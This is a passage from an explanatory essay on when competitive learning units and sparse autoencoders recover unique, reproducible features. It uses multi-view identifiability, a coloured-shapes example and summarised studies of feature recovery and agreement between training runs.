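| Values per view | Sum of ranks for five classes | Condition met |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3 | 9 | no |
| 4, 4, 4 | 12 | yes |
| 5, 5, 2 | 12 | yes |

A larger number of yes-or-no properties also works, because several can be combined into one view. Allman and colleagues give a general formula for a sufficient number, $2\lceil \log_2 r \rceil + 1$, which is seven for $r = 5$ classes. But six are enough under the same condition, because three pairs make three views with four values each.

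Two views are never enough to determine the tables uniquely. With two classes and two yes-or-no views, the observer can measure three independent frequencies, but there are five unknown probabilities. A third view raises both counts to seven.

The guarantee is lost if even two breeds, such as beagles and poodles, have the same distribution of coats. Two rows of the coat table are then identical, so its rank is 1, and even if the other views have the maximum rank of 5, the sum is only 11, which is too low for the theorem to apply. The classes might still be identifiable, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

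Photographs rarely provide views that are independent within a class. Lighting, age and pose affect both a dog's head and its coat, so the two views remain dependent even within a breed. Self-supervised training uses only two crops, and they share a background too. The theorem also assumes that the number of classes is known. Training a group of five competing units doesn't normally test whether the views are independent for each winner, so the group could learn a different division from the one the theorem identifies.

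Researchers may not need exact uniqueness when they have many observed variables, because the remaining ambiguity may be too small to matter. Cui and Xu (2026), in *Identifiability of Latent Variable Models with Flexible Latent Distributions*, show that exact uniqueness fails almost everywhere when the hidden variables can have flexible distributions. But the range of parameters that fit the data equally well shrinks very quickly as the number of observed variables $p$ grows, at a rate of $\exp(-c(\log p)^2)$.

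### What breaks the tie in practice

Competing units often do find recognisable categories, so something other than competition must favour them. In the networks of the 1980s, this was the overlap between inputs, which produced letter detectors but couldn't separate horizontal lines from vertical ones. Overlap would also determine how the coloured shapes are grouped if each one turned on one input line for its colour and another for its shape. A red square and a blue circle would then have no active input line in common, so the mixed division would end in ties, just like the division into horizontal and vertical lines.

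Other input lines would lead to different divisions:

| Input lines | Stable divisions |
|---|---|
| red, blue, square, circle | colour, shape |
| red, blue, mixed 1, mixed 2 | colour, mixed |
| one line for each of the four inputs | colour, shape, mixed |

The learning rule is the same in every row. Colour and shape have an advantage only if the designer or the earlier part of the network has already represented them.

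Architecture and group size can also rule out a division. Let $x$ be 0 for red and 1 for blue, and let $y$ be 0 for square and 1 for circle. The inputs are then the corners of a square. If two units compute weighted sums of $x$ and $y$, a straight line separates their wins, so neither can win exactly two opposite corners, as the mixed division requires. With a third unit, the activations could be $0.5$, $y - x$ and $x - y$. The first unit would then win the red square and the blue circle, and the others would win one input each. A hidden layer before the group would also make the mixed division possible with two units.

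In self-supervised training, the choice of image alterations has a similar effect. If the procedure recolours the two copies of a picture at random, a unit for colour or for the mixed division may win for one copy and lose for the other. Only shape gives the same winner every time, and two groups might both learn it while neither represents colour.

Broad labels can determine which concepts the units learn. If the labels are "red" and "blue", and each label has its own group of two units, the only distinction left within each group is square against circle. But if the labels follow the mixed division, one group has to separate red squares from blue circles. Its units then differ in both colour and shape, so there is no way to tell which of the two they represent.

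More data of the same kind won't always help. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that reconstruction can't reliably separate two features that always occur together unless the method makes further assumptions. If every red object in the data is square and every square object is red, a "red" unit and a "square" unit win the same inputs.

### Recovering features that are known to exist

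Sparse autoencoders can test these limits with many features. Their results help show whether good reconstruction with few active features is enough to find the true ones. Most of these results come from flat dictionaries without fixed groups, so they don't directly measure what one-winner groups would do.

In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) generated data from 256 known features, each a random direction in a 64-dimensional space. In the simplest version, each feature was active in one of every 32 samples, so about eight were active at a time. In other versions, some features could be active only when a parent feature was also active. The autoencoders used a penalty on total activity. A feature counted as recovered if the dictionary contained a direction whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.95, and each direction could count for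 only one feature.

None of the 200 training runs recovered all 256 features. In the best of ten settings, an average of 3.6% of them, or about nine, had a match. That setting used a dictionary of 512 features and produced most of the 215 matches across all runs. With the same penalty but a dictionary of 256 features, the average was 0.1%.

The autoencoders nevertheless rebuilt the data almost perfectly. For a typical true feature, the closest dictionary direction had a cosine of between 0.47 and 0.73, depending on the setting. Random directions would reach about 0.35, so training had moved the dictionaries closer to the true features without isolating them. The share of features active on each sample was also 10 to 28 times as large in the dictionaries as in the true code, although this counts any activation above a hundred-millionth.

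Training for twice as long made almost no difference in the one setting where Plascencia tried it. A faster training method, applied to all 165 planned settings, never produced full recovery in 3,300 further runs, and the best average was 4.6%. But every run used the same 256 true directions and the same simple type of autoencoder, and eight active features in 64 dimensions may be an especially hard case. Theoretical work suggests that sparse coding can recover such features in principle, so the failure may be due to this way of training rather than to the data.

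### Agreement between training runs

Nobody has a list of the true features of a real language model, but researchers can check whether two training runs find the same ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of autoencoders on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed. These autoencoders had no groups either. The researchers matched features one-to-one between the two autoencoders and counted a match as a shared feature if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 for both the input weights and the output directions.

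Dictionaries of about 32,000 features for Pythia-160M shared 42% of their features, and dictionaries of about 131,000 for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. The shared percentage was lower for larger dictionaries and rose with longer training. Among nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a run appeared in none of the other eight.

The type of competition mattered too. Autoencoders that keep only the largest activations learned less reproducible features than those with a penalty on total activity, even at similar levels of sparsity. Keeping only the largest activations is a stricter form of competition, in which the whole dictionary is one group with several winners.

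Many features that appeared in only one run were still easy to interpret. One run had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, with an explanation that scored 0.87 out of 1. Its counterpart in the other run had a similarity of 0.10 to it and seemed to respond to short strings of characters inside longer words. Being easy to interpret is therefore no evidence that another run would find the same feature.

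In the coloured shapes example, such disagreement can arise even when training succeeds. Suppose two networks each pick one of the three valid pairs of divisions at random. They pick the same pair a third of the time, and otherwise have one division in common. On average they share two thirds of their units, although both identify every input correctly.

Later work suggests that something similar happens in sparse autoencoders. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Gerasimov and colleagues in which the unstable features changed from run to run, but the subspaces they clustered in recurred. Those features also contributed little to reconstruction.

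Ghosh and colleagues ran their own experiments, also with ungrouped dictionaries, comparing autoencoders trained on less data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For one design on Gemma 2-2B, the share of features that closely matched the reference rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million, while reconstruction came close to the reference much earlier. They prove that the features will eventually agree as the data grow, but the proof assumes a unique best solution, which the coloured shapes do not have.

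### What it means for a unit to have learned a concept

A unit can also match a concept in several senses. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026, a different team from the one that wrote *HiPACE*) treats a concept as a set of inputs and distinguishes these senses by comparing that set with the set of inputs that activate a unit. A unit detects dogs if it responds to every dog, even if it also responds to lorries. It separates dogs if it responds to every dog and to nothing else in the data. It approximates the concept if the two sets also nearly match on possible inputs outside the data.

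For units that set negative activations to zero, geometry determines which concepts a single unit can separate. One unit is enough only if the smallest convex shape around the concept's members doesn't touch the smallest convex shape around everything else. In the example of four coloured shapes at the corners of a square, red and blue lie on opposite sides, so one unit can separate them. The two halves of the mixed division lie on crossing diagonals, so separating them takes more than one unit. Two units can do it together if each excludes one of the unwanted corners and the concept counts as present only when both are active.

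Competition changes this calculation, because a unit also stays silent wherever a competing unit is stronger. In the three-unit group described above, this lets a single unit represent the mixed pair. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments on pictures and restaurant reviews, 12 of 15 concepts had their best match in a single unit from an autoencoder that keeps only the largest activations. This is some of the clearest evidence that competition can make individual units more selective, although those autoencoders had no fixed groups. But competition can also make a unit selective for a set that nobody would call a concept.

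The researchers also examined 36 public autoencoders for Gemma 2-2B, again without groups, and looked for units that match the first letter of a word. For each letter, they took the most selective unit that responded to at least 70% of the words starting with it. That unit closely matched the letter in only 5% of cases. The unit for "b" also responded to "getBean" and "listBox", and these units generally favoured words with the letter in second place, so they seem to represent something like "this letter near the start".

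Ordinary tests can miss such a mismatch. A rule describing the "b" unit scored 0.93 on held-out words from the test set but only 0.55 on the model's whole vocabulary. Apparent hierarchies can also mislead. In artificial data without parent or child concepts, the units that covered a central cluster also covered more than 90% of its outer neighbours, but the units that covered those neighbours covered only about 70% of the central cluster. A researcher might have called the central cluster the parent, although the difference came only from its position.

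None of these studies measured how well grouped dictionaries agree between runs. A researcher could train two of Muchane and colleagues' two-level autoencoders with different seeds, match their parents one-to-one, and then match the children within each pair of parents. Matching the children of randomly paired parents would provide a baseline. If the parents were stable but their children depended on the seed, the groups would represent reproducible concepts, but the variations within them would be partly arbitrary.
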